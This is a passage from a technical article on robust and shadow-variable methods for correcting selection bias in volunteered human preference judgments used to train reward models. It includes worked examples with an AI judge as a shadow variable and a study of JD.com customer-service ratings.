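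The cut-off between large and small losses differs from one $x$ to another, so a second neural network, $\alpha(x)$, learns it alongside the predictor. If $\ell$ is the predictor's ordinary loss, the two networks together minimise the average of

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\ell+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\alpha(x)+\Big(\Gamma-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\max\big(\ell-\alpha(x),\,0\big).$$

This derivation assumes a continuous outcome, but the yes-or-no case is simple enough to solve directly. As a worked example, take one comparison and a limit of $G$. The adversary moves the true share as far as allowed against the model's prediction. If 50% is within the allowed range, the safest prediction is 50%. Otherwise it is the end of the range closest to 50%. A learned gap of $d$ therefore becomes

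$$\operatorname{sign}(d)\,\max\big(|d|-\log G,\;0\big).$$

With $G=1.65$, the gap of 0.85 in the 70–30 example shrinks to 0.35, and a gap of 0.5 disappears. Removing the gap is correct for the evenly split comparison, where selection alone produced a gap of 0.5 in favour of flattery, but a real preference of that size would be removed too. If people truly prefer the plain response by 0.3 and selection makes flattery appear to lead by 0.2, the result is a tie, because worst-case training can shrink the apparent gap but doesn't identify the direction of the selection.

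A reward model also has to give each response a single score, and the shrunken gaps may not add up. With $\log G=0.5$, gaps of 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C become 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. No set of scores fits all three, so the fitted scores depend on how often each comparison appears in the data. Sahoo and colleagues deal with restricted models by weighting the data to match the target's mix of recorded features, so the developer must know that mix.

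In one test of the method on health data, they resampled hospital patients' records to distort the distribution of lengths of stay, then trained models to predict how long a patient would stay. As $\Gamma$ rose, predictions got worse on the distorted population and better on the original one.

In the other test, they trained models to predict anxiety and depression scores using 2021 data from the Household Pulse survey, which only 2–10% of people answer. They then tested the models on a telephone survey with a 44% response rate. As $\Gamma$ increased, the test loss fell and then rose. They could see this from the telephone survey, but a developer with only volunteers' judgments would have no comparable data for telling when $\Gamma$ is too large.

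Other methods let the adversary choose from a different set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model against every distribution within a set distance of the training data, including those with a different mix of prompts. The adversary can therefore focus on prompts whose labels are hard to predict instead of on hidden selection. In a small example by Sahoo and colleagues, an adversary of this kind left the prediction for one group unchanged and lowered the prediction for the other enough to reverse their order.

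*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary change only the preference probability of each comparison. If a share $q$ of judgments favours a response, the adversary can move that share by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ controls how much change is allowed. With $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.04$, the limit is about 9 percentage points. When a comparison has only one judgment, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the adversary cannot change it and training is the same as usual. Because many preference data sets have one judgment per comparison, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values if a developer wants protection in these cases too.

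Very large models can make all these methods ineffective, just as they can with weighting. If a model fits every training judgment perfectly, the adversary has no large losses to exploit. Sahoo and colleagues therefore stopped training early, when the worst-case loss on held-out data was lowest.

### Shadow variables

Bounds can also shrink if a recorded variable is related to the opinions of people who didn't answer. A shadow variable is related to the verdict but, given the verdict and the recorded covariates, is independent of whether the person answered. An instrument, by contrast, affects whether people answer but not what they say. *Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding from Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Zheng, 2023) uses people's political knowledge as a shadow variable for their opinion of officials in a follow-up survey. This assumes that, among people with the same opinion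 who made the same choice about joining an earlier online session, those with more political knowledge are no more likely to reply.

As a worked example, suppose a platform displays 100,000 comparisons between a flattering response and a plain one. People are evenly split, and as before, 16.5% of those who prefer flattery answer, compared with 10% of the others. An AI judge also picks a winner in every comparison. It picks the flattering response in 70% of cases where the person prefers it and in 40% of cases where the person doesn't. The log would contain these counts:

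| | AI picks flattering | AI picks plain |
|---|---|---|
| Person answers, prefers flattering | 5,775 | 2,475 |
| Person answers, prefers plain | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Person doesn't answer | 47,225 | 39,525 |

Let $w_F$ be the number of silent people for each one who answers among those who prefer flattery, and $w_P$ the same number among those who prefer the plain response. If the AI's pick is a valid shadow variable, the same two numbers apply in both columns:

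$$5{,}775\,w_F+2{,}000\,w_P=47{,}225,\qquad 2{,}475\,w_F+3{,}000\,w_P=39{,}525.$$

The solution is $w_F=5.06$ and $w_P=9$. Adding the people who didn't answer to the 8,250 and 5,000 who did gives 50,000 on each side, which is the true split. The AI judge is often wrong and is biased towards flattery, but neither fault matters here because the method never treats its choices as people's judgments.

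### Reading customer-service chats

When there are more possible answers than AI scores, the equations no longer have a single solution, but they still limit the possible solutions. Hongyu Chen, David Simchi-Levi and Ruoxuan Xiong developed this idea for star ratings in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*. Let $a_{fv}$ be the share of all customers who submit a rating of $v$ and whose conversation gets the AI score $f$, and let $b_f$ be the share who submit no rating and whose conversation gets the score $f$. The unknowns are again the $w_v$, the number of silent customers per rater for each star value $v$.

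A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Without the AI score, one program finds the lowest possible average rating and another the highest:

$$\min\ \text{or}\ \max\ \sum_{v} v\,a_v\,(1+w_v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_v a_v(1+w_v)=1,\quad w_v\ge 0,$$

where $a_v$ is $a_{fv}$ summed over the AI scores. The constraint says only that everyone has some opinion. The lowest average gives every silent customer one star and the highest gives them all five, as in Manski's argument.

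With the AI score, the objective stays the same, but the silent customers have to add up separately for each score:

$$\sum_v a_{fv}\,w_v=b_f\quad\text{for every score } f,\qquad w_v\ge0.$$

For instance, if the AI judged few of the silent customers' conversations unresolved, the programs no longer allow solutions in which nearly all of those customers were furious. The analyst solves both programs within each group defined by recorded covariates and averages the results across groups.

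To test the method, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong took 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which independent annotators had rated from one to five. They hid some of the ratings, using a language model to play a customer with a given persona and estimate how likely that customer was to leave a rating. To construct the shadow variables, they prompted language models to assess each dialogue from the viewpoint of that customer, a typical customer or a neutral auditor. Each prompt covered the overall rating, whether the problem was solved, or how well the system handled the request. The full design had 12 prompts, three models to read the dialogues and three to simulate who left a rating.

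The intervals were on average 0.23 stars wide, compared with 2.05 without the AI readings. Their midpoints missed the true average by 0.06 stars, an error about 41% smaller than that of classical methods for data missing not at random. The readings correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.29 to 0.39. Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest intervals, at 0.16 stars. Having the AI impersonate the specific customer gave wider intervals than having it take the auditor's view, and risked picking up traits that affect who leaves a rating.

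The reduction in width is impressive, but the setting was fairly easy. A width of 2.05 on a five-point scale means about half of customers left ratings, far more than in most chat products. The ratings also varied little, with 69% at four stars, and the classical methods were off by only about 0.1 stars.

Language models also simulated customers' choices about whether to leave a rating, so the experiment can't show whether real customers satisfy the shadow condition. In about a quarter of the combinations, a statistical test detected violations even among the simulated customers, as the AI reading still predicted who left a rating after accounting for the rating itself. These violations were small. For every prompt, the chance of leaving a rating differed between AI readings by less than 4.5 percentage points on average among dialogues with the same rating.

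### An AI judge as a shadow variable for comparisons

A platform could run an AI judge on every comparison it displays, including the skipped ones. Among people with the same verdict and the same recorded covariates, the judge's score must be unrelated to who answered. The judge can meet this requirement despite its known preference for long responses.

An AI judge given only the prompt and the two responses produces the same score whichever user sees them, so the score helps only when the analyst pools different comparisons. The calculation then has the same form as the earlier one with coding and travel prompts, with the AI's score in place of the topic. It also has the same weakness, because anything in the text that affects both the score and people's readiness to answer will violate the condition unless the analysis accounts for it.

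Length could easily do this. Suppose the flattering response is short in half of 100,000 comparisons and long in the other half. In each half, half of people prefer the flattering response, and their preference doesn't affect whether they answer. However, they answer 20% of the comparisons when it is short and 10% when it is long. When it is short, the AI judge picks it in 60% of cases where the person prefers it and 30% of cases where the person doesn't. When it is long, the judge picks it in 80% and 50% of those cases, respectively.

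The volunteers split 50–50, which is correct. But when the flattering response is long, people are more often silent and the AI picks that response more often. An analyst who hasn't recorded length sees many silent people in comparisons where the AI chose flattery and infers that they prefer flattery. Solving the two equations puts the share preferring flattery at 61%, so the correction has created a bias. Solving them separately for each length gives 50% in both cases.

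Tone can cause the same problem. Users of Meta's chatbot gave more hearts to messages that said goodbye, and an AI judge might also favour a warm ending. Warmth is harder to measure than length, and an analyst may not think to include it.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong offer a sensitivity analysis for such failures. Among people with the same verdict, it lets the odds of staying silent vary with the AI's score, by a factor of up to $e^{\rho}$ from the group's average. The programs remain linear. In the length example, a factor of 1.13 is just enough to allow for the violation, and it widens the estimate of 61% to a range from 49% to 74%. The range contains the true value, but it also includes 50%, so allowing for a small violation of the shadow condition leaves the ranking uncertain.

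Strength of preference is harder to deal with than length because it's part of the preference itself. Suppose people answer mainly when one response seems much better to them. Among those who prefer A, the ones who strongly prefer it are then more likely to answer, and an AI judge is also more likely to pick A in their comparisons. The AI's pick therefore predicts who answers even after accounting for which response they prefer. If annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, the analysis can condition on that instead of on the choice alone. But a yes-or-no score can't determine all the unknowns this adds, so the result is a range.

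A platform could check the condition with the week-long audit of users' own chats described earlier, if it also recorded which comparisons users had answered unprompted. If the condition holds, then among users with the same verdict, the AI's score should not predict which comparisons were answered unprompted.
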